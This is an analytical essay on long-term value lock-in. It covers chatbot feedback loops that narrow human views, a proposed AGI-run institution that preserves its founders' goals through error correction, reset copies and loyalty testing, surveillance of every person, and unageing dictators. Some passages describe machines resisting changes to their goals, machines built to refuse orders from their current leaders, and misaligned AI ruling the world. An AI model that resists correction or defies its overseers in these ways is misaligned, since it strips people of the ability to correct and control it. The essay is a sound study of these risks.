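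Developers could have a more lasting effect by training every assistant towards the same fixed values. For example, suppose two groups have no contact, their circumstances favour values of +1 and −1, and a developer favours 0. If the developer influences the assistants as strongly as the users do, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 under the standard settings, and stay there for as long as the developer keeps its values fixed. Unlike in the unplanned loop, somebody has chosen the developer's values and can change them.

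How well a network follows changes also depends on how connected the affected people are. If 10% of people have assistants with outdated estimates, a network with random connections follows changes about 10% less well. The loss is much larger in a network where a few people have very many connections and those people are among the 10%.

The model comes closest to real stability as assistants approach complete control over what their users learn about the world, because the lag then grows without limit. Short of that extreme, assistants in the model slow change but don't stop it. The model has no births or deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues limit its conclusions to changes within a generation. It also assumes that values should adapt to new circumstances, although a lag could be useful if a society were losing its respect for human rights.

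### What happens to real people's views

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026), an opinion article, reviews evidence that language models make people's writing and thinking more alike. Writing polished by a model varies less in complexity and reveals less about the writer's politics, personality or age. People who use ChatGPT to generate ideas produce more of them, but different users' ideas are more alike. Researchers also asked GPT-3.5 questions from an international values survey 1,000 times, and its answers varied much less than people's do.

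Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that different chatbots gave very similar creative answers.

Most of this evidence concerns work that people produce with a model's help, and that work might become varied again if they stopped using the model. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that there are no long-term studies of whether people's reasoning changes or whether any such change is reversible.

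The loop also depends on chatbots changing what people believe, and the evidence on this is mixed. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions, although nobody had designed them to persuade. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), 4,088 Americans discussed political topics with language models, and their answers moved by about one point on a ten-point scale. But one conversation may be a poor guide to lasting effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment on support for a universal basic income, in which the persuasion had little effect.

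Chatbots can weaken people's existing beliefs as well as reinforce them. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 participants, who became less polarised on those issues. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. These results are still compatible with a loss of diversity, since people who all move towards the middle become more alike.

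Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news service, reports that every model in one study shifted its answers towards the political stance a user had stated. A chatbot like that might make each person's views more stable while keeping people different from each other. The effect of chatbots on the diversity of people's views therefore depends partly on whether they give everyone the same answers or tell each user what they want to hear.

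### What would keep the narrowing in place

Companies replace their models quickly. WildChat's single year of data includes three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4. Replacement alone doesn't break the loop, because new versions learn from users of old ones. But with each replacement, the company can change the training data or the values it aims for. OpenAI and the AI company Anthropic publish documents setting out how their models should behave, and they can revise them. Anthropic published a new one in January 2026. Some researchers are also working on training methods that reward rare but good answers, though Sourati and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether these methods restore real diversity.

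If new chatbot versions arrive twice a year, a narrowing of views would have to survive two million replacements to last a million years. For a 90% chance of that, the risk that any one replacement ends it would have to be about 1 in 19 million. If the risk were one in a thousand, the narrowing would last about 500 years on average. That estimate excludes everything else that could end it, such as new evidence, political movements or people losing interest in chatbots.

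The loop is therefore more likely to narrow the range of people's beliefs temporarily than to stabilize them in the long run. It could begin without anyone planning it, but it would continue only while companies kept building models that sustained it and people kept trusting those models. Both could continue for a while as a by-product of selling chatbots. Making the loop last much longer would probably require somebody to stop developers from changing their models and users from finding other sources.

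A temporary narrowing of views could still affect the long run if something else made values permanent during that time. For example, if people passed their values on to AI systems that then kept them, nobody would be left to pass on the views that had already disappeared.

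## An AGI-run institution built to last

The most elaborate plan for keeping values fixed relies on AI systems that retain the goals people give them. The AGI-run institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe might aim to make major decisions democratically, enforce a ban on certain weapons, or ensure that people honour a particular religion. It would have to preserve an exact record of what its founders wanted, keep its AI systems working towards that, and stop everyone else from interfering. If the design would work, making values permanent would take no more effort than building and running such an institution.

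### Storing minds instead of documents

Founders have always had to leave their wishes in writing, which never covers every case. We can't tell what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought of moral dilemmas from new technologies, because they didn't record enough of their views. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind that can answer questions. It could be a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a particular person's brain) or a newly designed AGI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

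Finnveden and colleagues mostly have newly designed AGI in mind. Emulated people would have human weaknesses, including a tendency to drift. Copies of the same person might also conflict, because each would care about its own happiness.

The stored mind wouldn't need to share the founders' values exactly. Suppose each human generation keeps 98% of its parents' values, while an AGI starts with only 90% of the founders' values but never has to pass them on. Inheritance preserves more for about five generations. After 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, inheritance would have preserved less than half of the original values, while the AGI would still have 90%.

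### Copying without mistakes

A stored mind is a very long string of ones and zeros, called bits, and hardware occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep three copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a bit is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three are, which has probability p³. The total is

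3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. The computer then corrects any copy that differs from the majority, so errors don't build up. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority falls to about one in a hundred million.

In a discussion of the paper on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, Finnveden calculated what it would take to preserve a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data for a billion years. The calculation assumes that each bit has about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of error per day, a rate for ordinary computer memory, and that a daily majority vote among copies corrects the errors.

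| Copies of each bit | Errors after a million years | Errors after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 44 trillion | Almost every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | About 2,000 | About 2 million |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million chance of any | 1 in 10,000 chance of any |

An earthquake could still destroy all five copies if they were in the same building, so Finnveden proposes keeping five copies at each of five separate sites, which takes 25 times the original storage. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day and takes a day to recover, the chance that all five lose it on the same day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. Another participant, Trammell, asked whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on spare copies would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden replied that the extra storage would be small if only a few crucial files, such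 as the minds of a few decision-makers, had this much protection.

The institution also has to think without mistakes. It can run each step of a calculation on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. Each extra piece divides the error rate by roughly the same factor, so the hardware for each step only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total work for a calculation of w steps is then proportional to

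w log w.

Going from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ steps makes a calculation a quadrillion times longer, but it only doubles the hardware per step.

All these figures hold only if errors are independent. Voting doesn't help if something corrupts every copy at once, such as a faulty software update or an order to delete them all. If that had a one in a million chance of happening each year, the data would last a million years on average, however many copies there were. Error correction deals very well with accidental damage but does little against attacks or bad decisions.

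### Keeping learning machines loyal

AGI systems have to keep learning about the world to be useful, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues take this possibility seriously because human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's values may be too.

The main proposed safeguard is to keep an untouched copy of the original mind and start it up whenever a decision is important or unclear. The fresh copy has had no experiences that could have changed its values, and it learns only what it needs to judge the case. The briefing could still influence its answer, so the institution could start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss their conclusions. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson quotes an earlier version of this idea, Shulman's proposal for groups of emulated workers in which a fresh copy from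 the same saved state would replace each worker after a short time.

For everyday work, the institution could test its machines thoroughly and keep resetting them to the tested state. When a job such as research requires a machine to build up knowledge over a long time, supervisors that spend much less time on the subject could approve each new idea and keep retesting the machine's motives. The testers should be at least as capable as the machine they are testing, so that they notice anything that would reveal the test to it. They could also examine the machine's internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

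Exposure to some ideas might reliably change the machines' goals. The institution could keep its machines away from those ideas or, at the extreme, stop all philosophy and technological progress. An incoherent set of values could survive this way because nobody was allowed to think about it. But an institution that stopped technological progress too early might never leave Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years.

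### Stopping rivals

The unamendable clauses in Mexico's 1824 constitution failed because people could write a new constitution. An institution with its own loyal army and workforce could prevent that. Finnveden and colleagues assume that such an institution starts with uncontested military and economic power and can build loyal AGI systems that far outnumber people. Strikes and mutinies then couldn't bring it down, because it wouldn't depend on human workers or soldiers.

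At the extreme, the institution could assign one AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. Doing this for everyone would have cost several times the world's annual output. But Finnveden and colleagues note that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to $100 per person per year within 12 to 38 years.

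They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it worldwide, from forming a power of similar strength, and from leaving to found a rival in space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack might do far more damage if one institution controlled almost everything.

Gaining that much power may be the hardest part. Powerful groups could agree to create such an institution, but it might also arise without agreement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice even if nobody had planned it. The project's AI systems would have to improve so quickly that everyone else fell far behind, and it is unclear whether they would. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*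 (2025) says that a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time because the government would face no competition from other states.

A world government may not be necessary, though. MacAskill thinks a single country could use the same methods within its borders, and two countries could design their military and police AI to enforce a treaty between them. A single country's AGI-run institution would last only if the country came to dominate the world or could reliably keep its share of power.

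### What people would build anyway

Many of these measures would be useful to an organisation that didn't care about the distant future at all.

| Measure | Ordinary reason to pay for it | What permanence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction and distant backups | Lost records and crashes are expensive | More copies |
| Testing, resetting and supervising AI | Faulty or disloyal machines can cause accidents and coups | Loyalty to the founders' goal instead of to current leaders |
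| Preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction | Survival | Very little |
| Stopping rivals | Leaders want to stay in power | Control over people leaving for space |
| Giving a copy of the original mind the final say | Little, because leaders usually prefer to decide for themselves | Nearly the whole cost |
| Banning ideas that might change the goal | Little, unless the ideas threaten the leaders | Most of the cost, including lost progress |

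Finnveden and colleagues make this point about weapons, which any civilisation has to deal with if it wants to avoid imminent destruction. In the forum discussion, Finnveden extends the point to error correction. Random errors might act less like slow value drift and more like cancer, splitting a future civilisation into quarrelling factions that an enemy could easily conquer. If so, even an institution that didn't mind drift would want to prevent the errors.

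Measured by cost, much of the design might well therefore arise as a by-product of ordinary security. But ordinary security keeps machines loyal to whoever is in charge, so they would follow new orders if the leaders changed their minds or were replaced. To fix values permanently, somebody has to build machines that will refuse such orders. This might take only a few extra lines in the machines' instructions, but most leaders would give up some of their own power by adding them, so this part of the design probably wouldn't arise by default.

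### Reasons to expect drift anyway

Machines might try to keep their own goals. Tomasik cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of a machine that loves books and learns that someone plans to make it enjoy burning them. The change would lead to fewer books, so the machine has a strong reason to resist it. People already try to bind their future selves with marriage vows and company bylaws. Machines could also copy themselves exactly or return to an earlier state of mind, which people can't do. Tomasik still has several doubts.

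There may be no single goal to preserve. Advanced AI could resemble an economy, in which many agents pursue their own aims and nobody chooses the overall result. Such a society could drift even if every agent kept its goals, because some agents would gain influence over others. Finnveden and colleagues' design works for a single mind whose values are scattered throughout it, because it stores the entire mind, so nobody has to locate the values. For a society of many agents, though, it works only if one mind, or many copies of it, takes charge. Tomasik accepts that a world government might manage this by editing rebellious impulses out of everyone's code. The objection is therefore stronger against stability arising by default among many independent AI systems than against the deliberate design.

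Tomasik also worries that digital goals are easy to edit. Human brains are similar and evolve slowly, which may be why some values appear in every culture, but software has no such limits. However, easy editing also makes drift easier to reverse, because an institution can restore an earlier version of a machine. Somebody still has to notice the change and control who can make edits, which again suggests that stability would take effort, though perhaps no more than a company would make to protect its software.

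An AGI that improves itself could also introduce harmful errors. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that modifies itself a billion times, with an independent chance of error each time, is almost certain to go wrong unless that chance is tiny. To have a 90% chance of making a billion changes without a harmful error, the chance of one in each change can be at most about one in ten billion. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI prove each change is correct before making it.

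Tomasik doubts that such proofs will be possible for systems that learn in messy, hard-to-interpret ways. He suspects a fundamental trade-off between a system's ability to learn without limit and how easy it is to prove things about it. A less intelligent system may also have difficulty checking a more intelligent one. Competing AI systems may be under pressure to improve quickly and check less.

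Finnveden and colleagues' design relies on testing instead of proof. Suppose one change in a million would corrupt a machine's goals, but four testers check every change, each missing 10% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, only one change in ten billion is both harmful and unnoticed, which gives the 90% chance over a billion changes. The institution could also make far fewer changes, because it would need only human-level AGI and, if it had no rivals, could improve its machines slowly or not at all. These replies seem good enough for an institution that already dominates the world, but they are much weaker for one that still has to compete.

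Tomasik's doubts about keeping a human in charge also apply to the stored judge. A human adviser might not understand a galaxy-wide network of machines that think much faster and know far more philosophy. A mind stored a million years earlier would face the same difficulty. The institution could explain more to it, but each explanation would move the fresh copy further from its original state and give the current machines more influence over its judgement. As Finnveden and colleagues say, using many copies and varied briefings would reduce this problem but not remove it.

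Tomasik also thinks it would be surprising if, out of all the life that has existed on Earth, 21st-century humans were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years. This is some reason to expect a lot of drift before anyone achieves goal preservation, but much less reason to think that nobody ever will, since an institution could preserve whatever values its founders had by then.

### If machines kept their goals in one place

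One commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that the elaborate safeguards might be unnecessary. If designers could cleanly separate an AGI's goals from the rest of its thinking, the AGI could learn anything without its goals changing. Lock-in would then be the default, unless the AGI valued being open to correction or was uncertain about its own goals.

Finnveden largely agreed. People could store the file of values with enough copies and error correction to make most of the paper's discussion of drift irrelevant. Finnveden had mainly been imagining AGI whose values are mixed in with everything else, as they are in humans.

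This exchange matters a great deal for how much effort stability takes, but it shows only that each machine's goals could be stable by default. An AGI whose permanent goal is to obey its owner will act differently whenever the owner changes their mind, and people who buy AI systems will often want that. The owner might also replace the values file, or a rival might destroy the machine. A stable society would also require either that the machines stop obeying people who change their minds or that those people's wishes stay fixed.

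### A mistake that every copy shares

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder problem in the same discussion. In Dai's example, a civilisation has permanently committed itself to maximising pleasure, and one of its AI systems finds a convincing argument that a new arrangement of matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument is convincing only because all the civilisation's AI systems share a flaw in their reasoning, and the new arrangement produces something else. By adopting it, the civilisation stops pursuing pleasure even though its official goal hasn't changed.

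Majority votes and fresh copies don't help here, because every copy has the same flaw. The earlier figure of one harmful change in ten billion depended on four testers making independent mistakes. If they all overlook the same things, three of them are redundant, and the rate rises to one in ten million. A billion changes would then produce about a hundred unnoticed corruptions.

Finnveden and colleagues suggested that an institution could block any reasoning likely to cause drift. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to recognise all such reasoning. Finnveden answered that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative". It would give most AI systems narrow jobs, have a few work on technology, and let none do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy. Finnveden added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai also questioned whether an institution could separate technological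 work from philosophy, since people often have to settle philosophical questions to use a new technology safely.

Civilisations that do want to think could have many people and AI systems review each argument. Finnveden's best guess is that competent civilisations that aimed for correct beliefs would probably reach them, at least where there is a correct answer. This is plausible, but their reasoning might also lead them to abandon their original values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that philosophically ambitious institutions might all end up behaving in much the same way, in which case only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could keep a wide variety of values.

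Dai thinks how much value lock-in would lose matters more than whether it is technically feasible, and asks us to suppose that the only workable method loses 99% of the universe's potential value. This is the right concern when asking whether lock-in would happen by default. People might accept backups and loyalty tests for ordinary reasons, but few would give up nearly everything they could achieve unless they cared a lot about permanence.

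### How long it might last

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain about aligning AGI and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

They are especially confident that people could build a civilisation that stays stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up economic growth and new technology. It would then have little need to learn, so its values would be fairly easy to protect.

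Lasting billions of years is harder, because the civilisation would eventually have to leave Earth, which requires some technological progress, and it might meet aliens with greater military power. Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which humanity's descendants would probably not see another civilisation for billions of years. A trillion years may also bring physical events that nobody can foresee, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old. Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden and colleagues still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

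These are probabilities that people could build such a society, not that they will. If people never solve alignment, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world in place of humans, and they leave open whether its rule would be stable.

### Why the first steps may be small

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group could work towards a million years of stability in stages, first making itself secure for a few decades and then using that time to prepare for the next few centuries. It could start before anyone knew how to build perfectly stable AGI, and even before it had decided what to preserve. A group that was reluctant to fix its values at the beginning might grow more confident in them over hundreds of years, until it was very unlikely to change its mind, so lock-in might not happen at any particular moment.

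Entrenchment can also deepen gradually, without anyone having a long-term plan at the start. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill describes a group that at first secures only its own position and later begins to fix particular laws or values. The same gradual process could give people more time to think. For example, the leading country in AI might pause development for a month, find that it needs longer, and keep extending the pause.

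Rapid change could force rulers to start building such an institution. If AGI made politics move a hundred times faster, a constitution with the historical median lifespan of 19 years would last about ten weeks. Leaders who wanted a 90% chance of preserving the constitutional order for the next 40 years would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of about 1,400. MacAskill expects rulers to have strong reasons to attempt something like this, since new weapons or highly persuasive ideologies could otherwise overthrow them, and widespread surveillance would reduce some of those risks.

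Keeping the same order for a million years, again with a 90% chance, would require lowering the hazard by a further factor of 25,000. Survival alone would therefore provide about three orders of magnitude of extra stability, and more than four would still be needed. The rest might take few extra resources once rulers had built the main safeguards, but Finnveden and colleagues also say that other factors could make each further step more demanding. The final steps may well be the hardest, since they involve protecting against problems that nobody has seen, including flaws that all the machines share.

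Even if permanence were expensive, a society might be willing to fund it if it were rich enough that everyone on Earth could still live in luxury. But someone would still have to want permanence.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Buying stability in stages is what makes MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" possible. The name comes from "longevity escape velocity", the point at which people's life expectancy rises faster than they age. If the leaders of a world government start with 10 secure years and each period is twice as long as the last, then after n periods they have been in power for

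10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years.

This passes a million years when n is 17. Their chance of reaching that point depends on whether each period is safer than the one before.

| Chance of failure in each period | Chance of lasting 17 periods | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 0% |
| 10% at first, then a tenth lower each time | 42% | 36% |
| 10% at first, then halving each time | 81% | 81% |

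A note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection that includes MacAskill's essay, gives the general rule. If H is the total hazard added up over all future time, the chance of lasting forever is

exp(−H).

The government has a chance of lasting forever only if H, the yearly hazard added up over all time, is finite. This requires the yearly hazard to fall faster than 1/t, where t is the time so far. Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the chance of failure is 10% in every period. The yearly hazard then halves from one period to the next, which is only about as fast as 1/t, so the government becomes safer over time but will still eventually fail. If the chance of failure per period also halves each time, the yearly hazard falls roughly as 1/t², and the government may last forever.

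In the most favourable case, almost all the danger comes in the first 70 years, so those years would mostly determine the outcome for the next million. The leaders have about an 83% chance of getting through the three periods that make up those 70 years, and an 81% chance of lasting forever.

But the arithmetic doesn't explain why the chance of failure should halve each period. Leaders might get better at testing their machines and might eliminate their rivals, which would make each period safer. But each period is also twice as long as the last, which leaves more time for drift and surprises. The motive for continuing may also weaken. The fourth period lasts 80 years and the fifth 160, so leaders with normal lifespans would soon be planning for a time when they would all be dead. Self-interest could sustain the process through the first few periods, but after that it would need either people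 who cared about later generations or rulers who expected to live much longer.

MacAskill thinks the process may have already begun. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have survived in modified form and gained influence for over 250 years. If the United States won a race to superintelligence and AGI then enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very long-run future. But their effort alone wouldn't have made their values permanent, because later generations had to keep choosing those values and someone would still have to build the AGI that enforced them.

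### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. That would reduce the standard deviation, a more intuitive measure of spread, by about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain. If most of the fall in variance comes from causes other than extinction or AI takeover, as MacAskill thinks, those causes would remove more than a sixth of the original variance.

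One reason for the estimate is that AGI seems likely to arrive in time. In 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts from the prediction website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the others, and thinks it would then probably try to protect its position. People in power have often tried to entrench themselves and suppress competing beliefs, as when Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people.

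The figure is an average over very different possibilities. It could mean that this century will almost certainly settle about a third of what is uncertain, or that there is a one in three chance of settling nearly everything and otherwise almost nothing will be settled. It also combines deliberate projects, such as an AGI-enforced constitution, with changes that might take no dedicated effort, such as settlers claiming star systems that nobody can take from them. Someone could accept the estimate and still think that very little will become permanent unless people try to make it so.

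## Rulers who do not age

A ruler who didn't age would have a selfish reason to make their regime last for centuries, and the regime would avoid the upheaval that can follow a leader's death. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill writes that death limits how long any set of values or power structure can last. But rulers also lose power in other ways, so removing this limit might make much less difference than it seems.

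### What changed when Stalin and Mao died

Caplan makes the best-known case that rulers' deaths matter. His main examples, in extracts from a book chapter that he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), are the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. Caplan told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2018 that within weeks of Stalin's death, Soviet policy changed in ways that Stalin would have had people shot for suggesting. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

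Caplan concludes that how long totalitarianism lasts depends on succession, because a totalitarian state can't shield its future leaders from comparison with freer countries without falling behind those countries. A leader who never died would not need successors. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reports that Caplan puts the chance of permanent totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5%, but argues that the risk is much lower.

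A commenter on Econlib suggested another reason successors tend to be milder. The first dictator gets rid of anyone almost as ruthless, so nobody equally brutal is left to take over. North Korea may be an exception because its ruling family can choose and train its own heirs.

Statistics on dictators' deaths seem to point the other way. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) argues that a death in office rarely creates an opening for regime change. Their summary of the evidence in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

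| Outcome | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

Part of the gap comes from which rulers die in office. Those who did had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with 7 for those who left in other ways, so their regimes were probably already more secure. The comparison of coups is also partly circular, since a coup is one of the other ways rulers leave office.

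These figures don't refute Caplan, because they count a regime as intact if the same group keeps power under the same rules. Communist parties went on ruling the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died, even though policy changed. According to The Scholar's Stage, a blog, Stalin's successors strengthened his institutions and made even the secret police and the labour camps follow more rules, but ideology was one of the successors' weak points. A dictator's death therefore seems to threaten a regime's values more than its institutions. Dictatorships built around one person are the exception, since 22% of them collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions.

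### How much longer would dictators rule?

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that dictators would rule about four years longer on average if they didn't age. He gave the figure in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

The estimate used political scientists' databases of national leaders, which include measures of how authoritarian each one was. Sandberg applied a standard statistical method called a Cox proportional hazards model. In its simplest form, it assumes that a leader's risk of losing power is

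h₀(t) × exp(b × age),

where t is the time the leader has been in office, h₀(t) is the risk that all leaders share at that point, and b measures how much age adds. Removing the effect of age gives an imaginary world in which leaders don't grow old. In the real world, they hold power for about 12 years on average, so four more years is an increase of about a third.

Sandberg described this as "playing around with a little statistical model". Wiblin later called it a paper, but Sandberg doesn't seem to have published it, so outsiders can't check which leaders it covers or how uncertain the four-year figure is.

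The result is plausible, though, because most dictators lose power before old age can kill them. Suppose a ruler has a yearly chance r of removal and a yearly chance d of dying from ageing. If both stay constant, the ruler can expect to rule for

1 ÷ (r + d)

years. Ending death from ageing raises this to 1 ÷ r.

| Removal per year | Death per year | Expected rule | Expected rule without ageing | Share who die in office |
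|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 8 years | 10 years | 20% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 13 years | 20 years | 33% |
| 1% | 3% | 25 years | 100 years | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 32 years | 1,000 years | 97% |

The same medical advance would give the ruler in the first row two more years and the ruler in the third row 75 more. If a share s of rulers die in office, ending ageing multiplies their expected rule by 1 ÷ (1 − s). This formula would give Sandberg's increase from 12 to 16 years if a quarter of rulers died in office.

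### The few rulers nobody can remove

Even with an average of four years, a few rulers could stay for centuries, and those few matter most for permanence. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die of natural causes and that most are removed by the people around them. That is much less true of dictators who have already ruled for a long time.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied the 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies, in *After Putin*. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, death was the most common way to leave office (31% of cases), while revolts ousted 24% and coups 10%. Death accounted for 40% of cases among long-serving rulers who had concentrated power in their own hands, and 50% among those who were also at least 65. By the formula above, ending ageing would roughly double the time this last group had left in power.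 The group must be small, however, so the 50% is a rough figure.

If rulers did not age, a small number of very secure ones could hold power much of the time. Suppose 2% of new rulers have a 0.1% chance of being removed each year, the rest have a 10% chance, and all of them have a 3% yearly chance of dying of ageing. Over a long series of such rulers, a country would spend about 8% of its time under the very secure ones. Without death from ageing, that share would rise to about 67%.

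We could easily fail to identify rulers like this in historical data, because they have all died of old age. For example, if five dictators each faced a 0.1% annual risk of removal, there would be an 86% chance that all five would stay in power for 30 years. If the annual risk were 1%, the chance would still be 22%. Seeing five dictators rule for 30 years and then die of old age therefore tells us little about whether unageing dictators would last for a hundred years or a thousand.

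Caplan thinks Stalin was one of these rulers. Stalin had a programme to extend his life, and Caplan gives an 80% chance that he would still have been in power in 2018 if it had worked. Caplan's reasons are that Stalin knew how to gain and keep absolute power, and that nuclear weapons protected him from other countries. When Caplan was told of Sandberg's result, he replied that Pol Pot's regime in Cambodia was the only truly totalitarian one to fall before its leader died.

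This reply relies on very few cases and overstates the importance of death. Caplan's standard examples of totalitarianism are Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Mao's China and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. Hitler's regime lasted as long as he did only because Germany's defeat ended both. Caplan could answer that neither country had nuclear weapons, but setting them aside leaves only Stalin and Mao as examples of rulers whom only death could remove.

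Even Caplan's 80% is far from permanence. An 80% chance of surviving the 65 years from 1953 to 2018 implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 290. At that rate, an unageing Stalin would have about a 3% chance of ruling for a thousand years and effectively no chance of ruling for a million. For him to have a 90% chance of ruling for a million years, the yearly risk would have to fall by a factor of more than 30,000.

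### Would rivals keep waiting?

The arithmetic so far assumes that the risk of removal stays the same when rulers stop ageing, which it might not.

Rulers who do not age could be ousted less often, because some rulers lose power in fights over who will replace them, and an unageing ruler could avoid choosing an heir. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz give the example of Robert Mugabe, whom Zimbabwe's army ousted after nearly 30 years because he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand Egypt to his son helped set off the unrest that led to the 2011 revolution.

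On the other hand, ambitious subordinates can now wait for the ruler to die. If rulers stopped ageing, subordinates would have to remove them or give up hope of the top job. In the third row of the table, the benefit of ending ageing disappears if the risk of removal rises from 1% to 4% a year. But subordinates who didn't age either would have more to lose from a failed coup, possibly centuries of life, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

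Sandberg proposes term limits for people who would otherwise hold on to jobs indefinitely. These work best where rulers are already fairly easy to replace. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by the political scientist Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their final permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get around the limit, and about half of those failed. But of 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, 12 then ruled for at least another decade or died in office.

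### Why dictators are already getting older

The average age of dictators has risen from 55 in 1950 to 65 now, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, compares three explanations. The data favour two of them: medical advances keep dictators alive for longer, and dictators have become better at holding on to power. The data give less support to the third, that dictators are older when they first take power.

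Those two trends reinforce each other. If a dictator has a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, ending ageing adds 2 years to their expected rule when their yearly risk of removal is 10%, but about 7 years when it is 5%. Longer lives will therefore extend dictators' rule more as they get better at preventing coups and revolts. Democratic leaders' ages have hardly changed, which Nyrup attributes to democratic institutions replacing them regularly. Ending ageing would therefore probably lengthen their time in office much less.

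Nyrup also links the rise in dictators' ages to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. These findings may not apply to rulers who don't age, since an old dictator today has little time left and may be in poor health.

Some current rulers are interested in living longer. In September 2025, a microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up a conversation between Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both then 72. Putin told Xi that biotechnology could let people keep replacing their organs, grow younger and perhaps become immortal. Xi answered that people might live to 150 by the end of the century. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity*, which recounts the exchange, also mentions a $26 billion Russian state initiative and scientists working on printed human organs. Stalin, who died at 74, was also interested in living longer. None of this is evidence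 that such treatments will work.

### A Stalin in every post

A ruler who didn't age could still die. If accidents and infections gave them a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, they would live for 2,000 years on average and would almost certainly die before reaching 20,000. They would need some kind of backup to rule for a million years.

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have uploaded his mind to a computer or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely. He could then have made enough copies to fill the Politburo (the Communist Party's top committee), the police and the army. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders didn't interfere.

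Most of the stability in this example comes from copying Stalin. An unageing Stalin with human subordinates would still have to watch them constantly. Copies of one person can also come into conflict, and Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed. The copies would need to share a loyalty to the regime, or to the original Stalin, that was stronger than their personal ambition.

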